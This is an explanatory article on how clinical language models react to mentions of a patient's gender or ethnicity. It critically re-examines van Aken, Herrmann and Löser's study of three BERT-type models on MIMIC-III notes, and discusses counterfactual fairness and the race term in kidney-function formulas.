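# Sensitivity of clinical language models to gender and ethnicity mentions, and the harm to disadvantaged patients

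## What are clinical language models, and what is sensitivity to a mention?

A clinical language model is a computer program that takes medical text, such as a doctor's admission note or a patient's question, and returns a prediction, an answer or advice. Some hospitals use these models to estimate which patients are likely to get worse. Doctors use them to summarise charts, and members of the public use them to work out what their symptoms might mean.

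Researchers who test clinical language models have noticed that the output sometimes changes when only the patient's stated gender or ethnicity changes. There can be a good medical reason for this, since some diseases are more common in women or in men. But the change can also come only from patterns in the records the model learned from, and then the model may make a patient look healthier than she is, so that she gets fewer tests. The concern took its present form when van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2022) compared three models in *What Do You See in this Patient?* and found that the most accurate was also the most sensitive to these mentions. A preprint was out by 2021.

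### Gender and ethnicity in clinical notes

Clinical notes are doctors' and nurses' records of why a patient came in, past illnesses, medicines and what the examination showed. The account of the current illness usually opens with a one-line description of the patient. Scientific American's *A Tool Doctors Use Every Day Can Perpetuate Medical Racism* gives an example that puts age, ethnicity and sex before the disease: a 21-year-old African American female with diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes).

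A demographic mention is a word or phrase that states or signals the patient's gender or ethnicity, such as "African American female." Pronouns repeat the patient's gender throughout a note. Changing the gender therefore requires changing the pronouns too, and even then a word like "prostate" or "hysterectomy" may reveal the original. Names signal both gender and ethnicity. Research databases usually remove them for privacy, but they remain in a hospital's live records and in a doctor's letter that a patient pastes into a chatbot.

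Clinical notes mention ethnicity less consistently than gender. *Differential Documentation of Race in the First Line* (Balderston, Gertz and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,200 admissions to one urban teaching hospital in the US and found the patient's race in the opening line for 26.9% of them. The figure was 33.1% for Black patients and 16.4% for White patients. Some of that gap may come from the mix of illnesses, because the sample included 200 admissions for sickle cell crisis, nearly all of them of Black patients. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of a mention were still 1.57 times as high for Black patients as for White patients. Black clinicians recorded race less often than White clinicians, and senior doctors did so more often than residents. The study covered only one hospital and six diagnoses, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. But mentioning race was a choice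 that depended partly on who was writing, and a model trained on such notes learns from those choices too.

A note may also contain traces of a patient's ethnicity without mentioning it. *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* examines how wording that casts doubt on a patient's account or supports it differs with the patient's ethnicity, using 13 million notes by about 12,000 clinicians. Swapping the explicit mention of ethnicity leaves this wording unchanged, so a test that does only that measures the model's reaction to the mention and misses whatever the model picks up from the rest of the note.

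### Two kinds of model

The older kind is a BERT-type classifier. Google researchers released BERT, a language model, in 2018, and medical versions soon followed. The classifier takes in a note and returns a probability for each outcome of interest, such as a 12% risk of death in hospital.

Developers build a clinical language model in two steps. In pre-training, they give the model an enormous amount of unlabeled text with some words blanked out, and the training procedure adjusts it until it fills the gaps well, such as by completing "patient denies chest ___" with "pain". In fine-tuning, they adjust the model to one task using a smaller set of examples with known answers. For example, *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) linked 49,832 intensive care discharge notes to a death registry so that models could learn to predict who would die within 30 days. One of its classifiers,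 ClinicalBERT, accepts only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is a few hundred words of a note that may be very long. If developers keep the beginning of the note and cut the rest, the input always includes the line with the patient's gender and ethnicity.

General chat models such as GPT or Claude are the newer kind, and they answer in words. They are also pre-trained, but on a far wider range of text and by predicting the next word, and then fine-tuned to follow instructions. A doctor or patient can ask one a medical question without training it further. The mortality study just mentioned used GPT-4 as a comparison without training it on the task.

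The distinction between the two kinds has blurred. *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction* (2026) fine-tuned both for the same predictions. On terse ambulance notes, the chat-type model DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.56 on a combined accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1, and ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, reached 0.49. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) also describes fine-tuning a large language model on hospital notes so that it gives usable probabilities. For sensitivity to a mention, the form of the output matters more than the type of model, because a probability can shift by a single point, while written advice either includes the scan or leaves it out.

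It is hard to tell how many hospitals run a classifier on their notes. The US government's health-technology office (ASTP, 2025) reported that 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI in their record systems in 2024, but that figure includes risk scores that use no free text. The use of chat-type models is easier to trace. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of physicians used AI to summarise charts and 17% used it to assist with diagnosis.

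Patients have taken up language models at least as fast. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by the US health-policy organisation KFF, found that 32% of American adults had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year, and 13% had uploaded personal medical material such as test results or doctors' notes. Of those who asked about physical health, 42% did not follow up with a health professional. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 15% of adults use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor. Black adults (35%), Hispanic adults (39%) and English-speaking Asian adults (56%) were more likely than White adults (29%) to use chatbots for health.

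### Two meanings of a good prediction

Counting correct answers is a poor way to judge a risk model. Of the 49,832 notes in the 30-day mortality data, only 1,830 are for patients who died. A program that always predicted survival would be right for 96% of the notes but would miss every patient who died.

Researchers therefore usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. An AUROC of 84% means that in 84% of pairs made up of one patient who died and one who survived, the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died. Random guessing would score 50%, and a perfect ranking would score 100%.

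A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. If it gives 100 patients a 20% risk of death, about 20 of them should die. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Dividing all of a well-calibrated model's predicted risks by three would leave the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but every risk would be far too low. The three models that van Aken and colleagues compared had AUROCs between 82.6% and 84.3% for death in hospital. Their average predicted risks for the same patients were about 33%, 24% and 12%, so at most one of those averages can match the actual death rate.

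A model could have an excellent AUROC and good calibration across the whole hospital and still predict different risks for a man and a woman with the same illness, because neither measure involves changing a patient's gender and comparing the predictions.

### Sensitivity to a mention

In an invented example, a classifier predicts a 22% risk of death in hospital for a patient whose note reads "67-year-old man with two days of fever and confusion, blood pressure 98/60, lives alone." When only the word "man" is changed to "woman", the classifier predicts 18%. This four-percentage-point difference is the model's sensitivity to the mention of gender in this case, and the two versions of the note form a counterfactual pair.

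How much four points matter depends on how the hospital uses the model's output. If the ward sends a senior doctor to everyone above 20%, only the man gets a visit. If the threshold is 10%, both patients get one. A chat model may give only advice instead of a number, such as "go to the emergency department tonight" in one version and "call your doctor in the morning" in the other. Chat models can also give different answers to identical text, so a single changed answer is weak evidence of sensitivity to the mention until someone has measured how much the answers vary when the text stays the same.

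Sensitivity to a mention is different from "sensitivity" in the usual medical sense, which is the share of sick patients that a test finds. Machine-learning researchers call that share recall. High recall is good, but high sensitivity to a mention may be good or bad, depending on whether the mention is medically relevant to the case. If it is irrelevant, it should not change the model's output, a property called robustness.

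### Behavioural testing

Software testers have long treated programs as black boxes, changing the input and watching the output without looking at the inner workings. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) brought this technique to language models in an organised form, with a method and tool named CheckList. They objected that developers judged models by accuracy on held-out data, because such data often contains the same biases as the training data and accuracy reduces a model's performance to one figure.

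CheckList has three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers, such as whether a model recognises that "The food is not poor" is not a complaint. An invariance test makes a change that should not matter and checks that the output stays the same. A directional test makes a change that should push the output one way. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet at an airline should not make a sentiment model rate the tweet as more positive.

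In one invariance test, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced one person's name with another in tweets to airlines. Google's commercial sentiment service failed 15.1% of the time, meaning that the predicted sentiment changed and its probability shifted by more than 0.1. The researchers also tested reading comprehension by giving a BERT model sentences of the form "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asking who the doctor was. The model wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. When the genders were reversed, it wrongly picked the woman only 3.2% of the time. The model's score of 93 out of 100 on the standard benchmark for its task did not reveal this problem.

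Passing such a test is weak evidence of fairness, though. The commercial sentiment services all handled sentences like "I am a black woman" correctly, but Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the services were not unfair enough to fail such simple tests.

An invariance test compares two outputs and needs no correct answers. This is useful in medicine, where the recorded diagnosis may itself be wrong more often for some groups than for others. However, the test shows only that the output changed, not which output was better. This hardly matters for names in airline tweets, because no name should change the sentiment. "Man" and "woman" in a clinical note are harder, because the risk of some conditions differs between men and women, so someone with medical knowledge has to decide beforehand whether the output should stay the same. The method is still used for clinical chat models. *Same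 Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) applies the same idea to the rewording of a case.

### Sensitivity, unequal accuracy and unequal care

A model's sensitivity to a mention, its unequal accuracy between groups, and unequal care for those groups can each occur without the other two, though people often confuse them. Three hypothetical wards illustrate this. Each has 20 seriously ill men, 20 seriously ill women, and a model that flags patients whose predicted risk is above 20%.

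| What is present | Predicted risk when "man" becomes "woman" | Ill patients flagged | Wait for treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sensitivity to a mention | Falls by 3 points | 16 of 20 men, 16 of 20 women | 1 hour for everyone |
| Only unequal accuracy | No change | 16 of 20 men, 12 of 20 women | 1 hour for everyone |
| Only unequal care | No change | 16 of 20 men, 16 of 20 women | 1 hour for men, 3 hours for women |

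In the first ward, every patient's risk is either below 10% or above 40%, so a shift of three points moves nobody across the threshold. In the second, the word "woman" has no effect on the model's output, but the ill women more often have symptoms that were rare in its training notes, so the model misses these women. They come to no harm because the doctors see every patient each hour, flagged or not. In the third, the model works equally well for both groups, but the staff respond more slowly when the flag is for a woman.

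Anadria, Giachanou and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Natural Language Processing*, consider a clinical language system fair if it neither perpetuates stigma and stereotypes about patient groups nor systematically denies them opportunities and resources. The women in the third ward lose out on resources, and no test of the model would reveal it. A swap test would detect sensitivity to the mention in the first ward, although nobody there goes without treatment.

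In a real hospital, the three may well be linked, with a lower score leading to a missed flag and the missed flag delaying treatment, but each needs its own evidence. Researchers can test sensitivity to a mention with only pairs of notes and a computer. To establish unequal accuracy, they must know who was actually ill. If the records omit some women's illnesses, the model's failures to detect them will not be counted as errors. To establish unequal care, researchers must follow what happened to the patients. Van Aken and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Zhang and others, which found that models trained on intensive-care records had higher recall for majority groups. This is evidence of unequal accuracy, even if swapping the demographic mention in those notes would change nothing.

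## What did the study that raised the concern find?

*What Do You See in this Patient?* exists as a 2021 workshop preprint and a paper published in July 2022, with identical results tables. In both, van Aken, Herrmann and Löser wrote that PubMedBERT, the most accurate of their three models, was also the most sensitive to mentions of gender and ethnicity. Their charts of predicted diagnoses support this, as far as one can judge from charts. Their figures for the risk of death do not, because on that task the predictions of CORe, a slightly less accurate model, changed more than PubMedBERT's.

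### The notes

The patient records come from MIMIC-III, a public database that Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016) describe in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*. It covers 38,597 adults who were treated in intensive care at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Their median age was 65.8 years, 55.9% were male, and 11.5% of hospital stays ended in death. Researchers can use the data after taking a short course and signing an agreement.

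A model meant to help at admission should use only what doctors know at that point, but few public notes are limited to this information. Van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration*, therefore made admission notes from discharge summaries. They kept only the sections a doctor could have written when the patient arrived, such as the main complaint, medical history, current medicines and physical examination. This gave them 48,745 notes of about 400 words each. The patient died during the stay in 5,136 cases (10.5%). The researchers used 70% of the data for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing, and kept all of a patient's notes in the same set.

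The later study used the same notes, with 9,829 in the test set, and two of the original prediction tasks. In one, the model estimates the patient's risk of dying in hospital. In the other, it estimates the probability that each of 1,266 diagnosis codes will appear in the record at discharge.

### The three models

All three models are BERT-type classifiers of the same design and differ mainly in the text used to pre-train them. BioBERT is the oldest. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *BioBERT*, took Google's BERT, already trained on Wikipedia and books, and pre-trained it further on about 18 billion words of biomedical abstracts and articles.

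Van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues created CORe (Clinical Outcome Representations) by giving BioBERT one more round of pre-training. In this round, the model receives two short passages, one from the admission part of a record and one from the discharge part, and predicts whether they belong to the same patient. In half of the pairs, the passages come from different patients. To do well, the model has to learn which outcomes tend to follow which symptoms and risk factors.

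Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020), in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, trained PubMedBERT from scratch on only biomedical text and gave it its own vocabulary. PubMedBERT treats "naloxone", a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, as one word, while BioBERT, which inherited BERT's general vocabulary, breaks it into four meaningless pieces.

After fine-tuning on the Boston notes, the models had these AUROCs:

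| Task | PubMedBERT | CORe | BioBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 83.75% | 83.54% | 82.81% |
| Death in hospital | 84.28% | 84.04% | 82.55% |

PubMedBERT scores about 0.2 points higher than CORe on both tasks. For comparison, a far simpler program that uses only which words occur in a note scored 79.15% at predicting death in hospital in the earlier project.

Neither version of the study gives confidence intervals for these scores. The test set includes roughly 1,000 deaths, so a standard approximation puts the margin of error for each mortality AUROC at about 1.5 points either way. The margin for the difference between two models is smaller because both ranked the same patients, but PubMedBERT's 0.24-point lead over CORe would still fall within it unless the two models ranked patients almost identically. "The most accurate model" therefore means the one with the highest score on this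 test set. PubMedBERT may well predict death better than BioBERT, which it leads by 1.73 points, but there is little reason to think it does so better than CORe.

### Rewriting every note

The researchers rewrote every note in the test set for each group, rather than comparing the real women with the real men, who differ in age, illness and much else. For gender, they made female, male and transgender versions of each note by changing the mention and all the pronouns. For ethnicity, they made White, African American, Hispanic and Asian versions and compared these with a version that had no mention of ethnicity. A program made the changes, using the phrases doctors had used to describe patients in the training notes.

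Doctors state ethnicity in only some notes, so many of these edits added a mention of ethnicity to notes that had none. The comparison with "no mention" therefore mixes the effect of mentioning any ethnicity with the effect of the particular ethnicity. Comparing the four named groups with each other avoids this.

The researchers also did not check the predictions against what happened to the patients, partly because a record shows only one of several courses an illness could have taken. The records are also incomplete. When doctors reviewed 20 of the notes for the earlier project, 60% lacked a code for at least one diagnosis or procedure that the text indicated.

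For each group, the researchers averaged the model's predictions over the whole test set. They then calculated how far the group stood from the others:

cᵢ = pᵢ − (Σⱼ pⱼ) / N

Here pᵢ is the average predicted probability of an outcome when every note describes a patient from group i. The sum runs over the other groups, and N is the number of them. The result, cᵢ, is positive if the model predicts a higher probability for group i than for the other groups on average. The study uses the formula for diagnoses, but CORe's predictions of death can illustrate it. The average predicted risk was 0.229 when every patient was described as transgender, 0.239 as female and 0.245 as male. The value for transgender patients is 0.229 minus 0.242, the average of the other two, or −0.013.

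Under this formula, the value for female patients is 0.239 minus the average of 0.245 and 0.229, or +0.002. A chart would show women as slightly above average, although CORe gives them a lower risk than men, because the transgender figure of 0.229 pulls down the average they are compared with.

Averaging also hides reactions that cancel out. If the word "woman" raised the predicted risk by five points for half of the patients and lowered it by five points for the other half, the average would not change. The typical reaction is therefore at least as large as the average shift, and individual patients may see much larger ones. The study does not report how many predictions crossed a decision threshold. *DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025), a later test of newer models on similar notes, did count these crossings as changed labels.

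### Predicted risk of death

These are the average risks of death that each model predicted for the same 9,829 notes:

| Patient described as | PubMedBERT | CORe | BioBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 33.5% | 23.9% | 11.9% |
| Male | 33.3% | 24.5% | 12.1% |
| Transgender | 32.6% | 22.9% | 11.7% |
| No mention of ethnicity | 33.3% | 24.3% | 12.0% |
| White | 32.9% | 23.5% | 11.9% |
| African American | 32.9% | 23.9% | 11.6% |
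| Hispanic | 33.1% | 23.7% | 11.8% |
| Asian | 33.0% | 23.8% | 11.8% |

The differences between the columns are far larger than those within them. About one patient in ten died, so BioBERT's average is close to the true rate, CORe's is more than twice that rate and PubMedBERT's is about three times it. Newer models can also overestimate the risk of death. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, gave a chat-type model the discharge notes of cancer patients. Its AUROC averaged 0.83, but it predicted that 69% of the patients would die within 90 days, and only 16% did.

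The shifts within each column are small. CORe would predict 243 deaths in total across 1,000 notes with no mention of ethnicity, and 235 if every note included the word "White". All three models gave lower risks when the note mentioned any ethnicity, which the researchers do not explain.

The models predicted nearly the same risk for men and women. CORe and BioBERT predicted slightly higher risk for men, and PubMedBERT predicted slightly higher risk for women. The earlier project tried the same swap with CORe on only 20 notes and found that predicted mortality was 5% higher for men on average, which the researchers considered medically reasonable. On the full test set, the gap is 0.6 percentage points, or 2.5% in relative terms. Twenty notes were evidently too few to estimate the effect reliably.

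Describing the patient as transgender lowered the predicted risk of death in every model. Only seven of the roughly 34,000 training notes described a patient as transgender. Van Aken, Herrmann and Löser suspect that most of these patients were young and that the models learned to associate the word with survival. If so, the word could lead a model to underestimate an older transgender patient's risk, even when her age is in the same sentence.

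### Which model reacts most to a mention?

CORe's predictions of the risk of death shift more than PubMedBERT's in all the comparisons below except "African American", where the two models shift equally. Adding "White" lowers the average predicted risk by 0.8 percentage points for CORe and 0.4 for PubMedBERT. Replacing "female" with "male" changes it by 0.6 and 0.2 points, respectively, and replacing "male" with "transgender" lowers it by 1.6 and 0.7 points.

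Percentage points may not be a fair measure here, because the models start from such different levels. A one-point drop is a larger relative change from 12% than from 33%. Log-odds correct for this. They are the natural logarithm of the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A word changes a classifier's raw score, which the program then converts into a probability. Log-odds are the scale of that raw score, so they reflect the word's effect more directly.

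For CORe, a risk of 24.3% means odds of 0.243 / 0.757 = 0.321 and log-odds of −1.136. With "White" in the note, the risk is 23.5% and the log-odds are −1.180, a shift of −0.044. For PubMedBERT, the risk changes from 33.3% to 32.9%, a log-odds shift of −0.018. The table below gives each change in percentage points, with the change in log-odds in brackets.

| Change in the note | PubMedBERT | CORe | BioBERT |
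|---|---|---|---|
| No mention to White | −0.4 (−0.018) | −0.8 (−0.044) | −0.1 (−0.010) |
| No mention to African American | −0.4 (−0.018) | −0.4 (−0.022) | −0.4 (−0.038) |
| No mention to Hispanic | −0.2 (−0.009) | −0.6 (−0.033) | −0.2 (−0.019) |
| No mention to Asian | −0.3 (−0.014) | −0.5 (−0.027) | −0.2 (−0.019) |
| Female to male | −0.2 (−0.009) | +0.6 (+0.033) | +0.2 (+0.019) |
| Male to transgender | −0.7 (−0.032) | −1.6 (−0.089) | −0.4 (−0.038) |

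The case against the headline claim is stronger when the shifts are measured in log-odds. PubMedBERT then has the smallest shift of the three models in every row except the first. Averaged over the four ethnicities, the shift is 0.015 for PubMedBERT, 0.022 for BioBERT and 0.032 for CORe. BioBERT, the least accurate model, has the largest shift for "African American".

These conversions are rough. The study gives its averages to three decimal places, and for BioBERT a change of 0.001 is about 0.01 in log-odds, so the order of BioBERT and PubMedBERT is uncertain. CORe's lead over PubMedBERT is too large for rounding to explain, except in the African American row. The log-odds of an average risk also differ from the average of the patients' log-odds, so the conversion understates the shift more for a model whose predictions lie closer to 0% and 100%. PubMedBERT's predictions would have to be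 much more extreme than CORe's for this to explain a two-to-one gap. The published figures cannot rule that out, but they give no evidence of it.

The mortality predictions showed the same pattern for age, the third characteristic in the study. CORe's predicted risk closely followed the patient's stated age. PubMedBERT's rose a little after 60 and steeply after 90, and BioBERT's hardly changed until the note gave an age over 90. For age, a weak reaction is the worrying one, because old age does raise the risk of death. CORe's predictions were also flawed, because they reproduced many chance peaks and dips in the training data.

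### Predicted diagnoses

The evidence for the claim about PubMedBERT must therefore come from the other task. The researchers present those results as heatmaps, with one coloured cell for each combination of group and diagnosis. A cell is red if the model gives the group a higher probability of that diagnosis than it gives the other groups, and blue if lower. The gender heatmap covers the 24 most common diagnoses in the test set.

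In that chart, PubMedBERT has the strongest colours, especially for transgender patients. It assigned most diagnoses a lower probability when the note described the patient as transgender, with a few exceptions such as drug abuse and irregular heartbeat. The predictions of CORe and BioBERT changed less. BioBERT's clearest change was a lower probability of urinary tract disorders in men, which makes medical sense because urinary infections are more common in women for anatomical reasons.

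The seven training notes are a plausible source of PubMedBERT's pattern. A diagnosis that affects one patient in ten has a 48% chance of being absent from all seven. A model could easily learn from that absence that transgender patients do not get the disease, when the actual reason is that the data included so few of them.

The researchers also describe PubMedBERT as strongly influenced by mentions of ethnicity, with smaller deviations in the other two models. PubMedBERT gave African American patients higher probabilities of hypertension and drug abuse, and Hispanic patients a higher probability of unspecified anemia. It predicted chronic kidney disease more often when the note mentioned no ethnicity.

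None of the models simply reproduced the differences between groups in the training data. In the gender charts, those differences are about ten times as large as the differences in the predictions. For example, chronic heart disease is well known to be more common in men, but the predictions show this only slightly. So the mention of gender or ethnicity had some influence, but most of each prediction came from the rest of the note.

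The study does not report how much more sensitive PubMedBERT was than the other models. Neither version gives the average size of the deviations in each chart, ignoring plus and minus signs, so readers have to judge by the depth of the colours. The colours also show differences in probability rather than log-odds. If PubMedBERT gives higher probabilities for diagnoses in general, as it does for death, its chart would have deeper colours even if each mention changed its raw scores no more than it changed the other models' scores. The log-odds check can't be repeated here because the study has no table of average diagnosis probabilities.

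The researchers looked at all the cells and may well be right that PubMedBERT reacted most on this task. But this finding is narrower than the one they stated. It concerns common diagnoses, relies on a visual comparison, and does not extend to the risk of death.

### A larger reaction is not always the more harmful one

Suppose the words "African American" change one model's scores for four diagnoses by +3, −3, +2 and −2 points, and another model's by −1 point each. The first model's scores change more, but the changes cancel out, so on balance these patients look neither sicker nor healthier. The second model's scores change less, but every change makes the patients look healthier.

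In the study, mentioning that a patient was African American lowered the predicted probability of many diagnoses, a pattern the researchers single out as potentially harmful. They feared that doctors who relied on such predictions would order fewer tests for these patients. They report the pattern for CORe and, less prominently, for BioBERT, the two models they call less sensitive.

The discussion section of the 2022 paper states that PubMedBERT has the larger sensitivity, and the next sentence gives the lower diagnosis risk for African American patients as an example of what might lead to undertreatment. Someone who read only that passage would associate the pattern with PubMedBERT, although it is stronger in CORe. A hospital that switched from PubMedBERT to CORe to avoid the pattern would get more of it, even though CORe is less sensitive overall.

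PubMedBERT's stronger reactions could also harm patients. A higher predicted probability of hypertension might lead to a useful check, but a higher probability of drug abuse might make a doctor doubt that the patient is in pain. The direction of the change can also differ between two tasks for the same model. CORe predicted lower probabilities of many diagnoses for African American patients, yet of the four ethnicities it gave them the highest risk of death and White patients the lowest. Nobody used these models to treat patients in the study, so the harm it describes is inferred from their predictions.

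### How far the comparison reaches

Three models are very few for a general claim about how accuracy relates to sensitivity. If the two were unrelated, the most accurate of three models would still be the most sensitive one time in three. The study also reports only one set of results for each model. Fine-tuning involves chance, for example in the order of the training notes, so fine-tuning PubMedBERT a second time might have changed how sensitive it was to the same words.

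The models may also differ in their fine-tuning, although the researchers wrote that they differed only in pre-training. CORe's score of 83.54% for diagnoses is the one that van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues had reported for a version that was also fine-tuned to predict more detailed diagnosis codes and the words in their descriptions. BioBERT's 82.81% is from a version without this extra training, and with it BioBERT had reached 83.17%. If the later study reused these versions, as the matching scores suggest, part of the difference in how CORe and BioBERT react to a mention could come from fine-tuning. There are reasons to expect that a better model might react more, but this comparison cannot separate their effect from that of incidental differences in training.

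Van Aken, Herrmann and Löser seem to have become more careful between the preprint and the published paper. They changed the heading of the key paragraph from "Best performing model is especially sensitive to gender and ethnicity mentions" to "Model scoring can obfuscate critical behavior." In the abstract, they replaced a line about allegedly best-performing models that had not always learned the most medically plausible patterns with the observation that models with similar AUROCs behave very differently. However, they kept the stronger claim in the published text, where they still describe PubMedBERT as both the best performer and the more sensitive model, and still say in the introduction that highly optimised models tend to overestimate the effect of some patient characteristics.

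PubMedBERT and CORe have almost the same AUROC, but they differ in how they treat age, in which diagnoses they associate with which group, and in whether they predict a higher risk of death for men or for women. These differences can't be inferred from the AUROC scores, and they exist regardless of which model is more accurate.

The published version adds a paragraph on limitations, in which the researchers accept that their test cannot show whether a change in a model's prediction is right or wrong. A higher predicted risk may help a group if doctors run more tests, or harm it if they give the wrong treatment or overlook another illness. The researchers were unsure even about the transgender mentions. A word that appears only seven times in the training data should arguably have little influence on a prediction, but a rare disease may also appear only seven times, and it ought to influence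 the prediction. They concluded that medical professionals are still best placed to decide which characteristics should count as risk factors, and how much.

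## When should a model react to gender or ethnicity?

A clinical language model that never reacted to a demographic mention would be unsafe. When a 30-year-old woman has sudden lower abdominal pain, doctors order a pregnancy test, because a pregnancy outside the womb can kill her. A model that gave men and women the same advice would either recommend the test to men unnecessarily or fail to recommend it to women. Fairness research outside medicine usually expects decisions not to depend on age, sex or ethnicity, but *A translational perspective towards clinical AI fairness* points out that some of these characteristics matter so much for diagnosis and treatment that developers can't hide them from a clinical model. Developers have to justify including or excluding each one, case by case.

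### Decisive, relevant and irrelevant mentions

A mention of gender or ethnicity is sometimes almost enough to determine the answer. Only a patient with a prostate can have prostate cancer, so changing "man" to "woman" should usually lower the model's predicted probability of prostate cancer to almost zero.

More often, the mention changes the probability of a condition without ruling it in or out. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) examines UTICalc, a calculator that estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in feverish children under two. One of its inputs separates girls and uncircumcised boys from circumcised boys, who get fewer infections. Getting a urine sample promptly from a child this young requires a catheter, and the calculator recommends using one when the risk is at least 2%. Suppose that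 6% of the girls and 1% of the circumcised boys with a certain fever have an infection. With equal numbers of each, a calculator that ignored sex would estimate a 3.5% risk for every child, and doctors would put catheters into 100 boys for every infection they found among them. BioBERT's lower probability of urinary disorders for men is a reaction of this kind.

In other cases, mentioning gender or ethnicity should make no difference. Two patients with the same broken wrist and the same pain need the same relief, whatever their ethnicity. Yet *What Do You See in this Patient?* cites a 2021 study by Logé and others in which language models suggested different pain treatment for different races and genders.

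In the same note, the word "woman" can be decisive for a possible pregnancy, relevant to a urinary infection and irrelevant to whether a broken wrist needs morphine. Whether a model should react to gender therefore depends on what someone wants it to predict.

A model may not be able to infer a transgender patient's anatomy or hormone levels from a gender word. A trans man may have a uterus and be able to become pregnant, and a trans woman usually still has a prostate, even after genital surgery. If a model reads "man" and rules out pregnancy for such a patient, it makes a dangerous mistake even though it has the patient's gender right. Hormone treatment can also affect test results. Testosterone, for example, builds muscle, which changes some blood results that doctors interpret differently for men and women. The model needs a list of the patient's organs and medicines, and if the note lacks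 one, a chat model should ask. PubMedBERT assigns a lower probability to most common diagnoses when it reads "transgender", which isn't justified because being transgender doesn't protect anyone from most diseases.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a formal standard for predictions about people who belong to different groups. Let A be the protected attribute, such as sex, X everything else on record about the patient, and U the background factors that nothing on record causes. Ŷₐ is the prediction the patient would get if A had the value a. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every outcome y and every other possible value a′,

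P(Ŷₐ(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷₐ′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

A woman should get the same prediction she would have got if she had been a man all along. Checking this requires a causal model of how the attribute, here gender, affects everything else. The researcher infers the patient's background factors from the record, changes the attribute, and recalculates everything that depends on it, including the prediction.

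Swapping a word in a note is a much smaller change, because it leaves the patient's weight, blood results and medical history as they were. Kusner and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car insurance example in which aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one ethnic group also prefer red cars but drive no worse than anyone else. If an insurer sets prices by car colour alone, swapping the ethnicity on the form doesn't change the price, yet the insurer overcharges that group. In a simple linear model, adding ethnicity corrects the price, because the model can then allow for the group's preference for red cars. Using ethnicity can therefore sometimes make a prediction fairer.

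Counterfactual fairness is too strict a standard for medicine. Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only information that the protected attribute does not influence. Sex influences height, blood counts, hormones and organs, so a model that met the standard this way would have to discard much of the clinical note.

Even a perfect predictor violates Kusner and colleagues' definition of fairness if the attribute is a cause of the true outcome. They accept this because they are thinking of outcomes such as loan defaults, where the link between race and default may come from employers' prejudice. But a model that identified every prostate cancer without error would also violate the definition, since the same patient born female would have no prostate.

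Ethnicity raises a further problem because nobody can say with any confidence what a Black patient's medical record would contain if she had been White from birth. Her neighbourhood, schooling and doctors might all have been different. Kusner and colleagues mention variants of their definition that permit some causal paths and block others. A hospital could then allow the effect of sex through anatomy but block its effect through a doctor's disbelief. These variants suit medicine far better, but somebody still has to decide which paths are legitimate, without help from the definition.

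### What ethnicity stands for

Ethnicity is a social category that correlates with ancestry, with where people live and what they are exposed to, and with how doctors have treated them. A model that has learned a correlation with ethnicity cannot determine which of these factors explains it.

Race and ethnicity are crude guides to ancestry. Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, note that geneticists find more variation within racial groups than between them. They also ask what a doctor should enter for a woman from the Dominican Republic who is both Black and Hispanic when a calculator has a separate correction for each. Earlier research cited in *What Do You See in this Patient?* found that clinical notes often assign patients the wrong ethnicity.

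How a model should react to gender or ethnicity depends on what the category stands for. If it stands for ancestry, a genetic test is better. Some researchers have proposed replacing the donor's race with a test for variants of the APOL1 gene when predicting whether a transplanted kidney will fail. If the category stands for environment, the patient's income, address or exposure to pollution is closer to the cause. If it stands for past treatment, the prediction may repeat past neglect. Vyas and colleagues describe a widely used tool that estimated patients' risk partly from their past healthcare costs. It gave White patients higher scores because the health system had spent more on them, which is a case of label bias.

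### The race term in kidney function

The best-documented example of a reaction to ethnicity is in the formulas used to estimate kidney function. Doctors rarely measure kidney function directly, and instead estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. The result is the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), and a low value means poor function. Two standard formulas multiplied the eGFR by 1.210 or 1.159 if the patient was Black. Their developers had found higher average creatinine in Black people and attributed it partly to greater muscle mass, but Vyas and colleagues report that later analyses cast doubt on this explanation.

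A patient in the US who is not on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once her eGFR is 20 or lower. If a Black woman's eGFR was 18 without the race term, the newer formula multiplied it by 1.159 and reported 20.9, so she did not qualify. A White woman of the same age with the same blood result did. The Black woman had to wait until her unadjusted value fell to 17.3. If kidney function declines by two points a year, the fall from 20 to 17.3 takes about 16 months.

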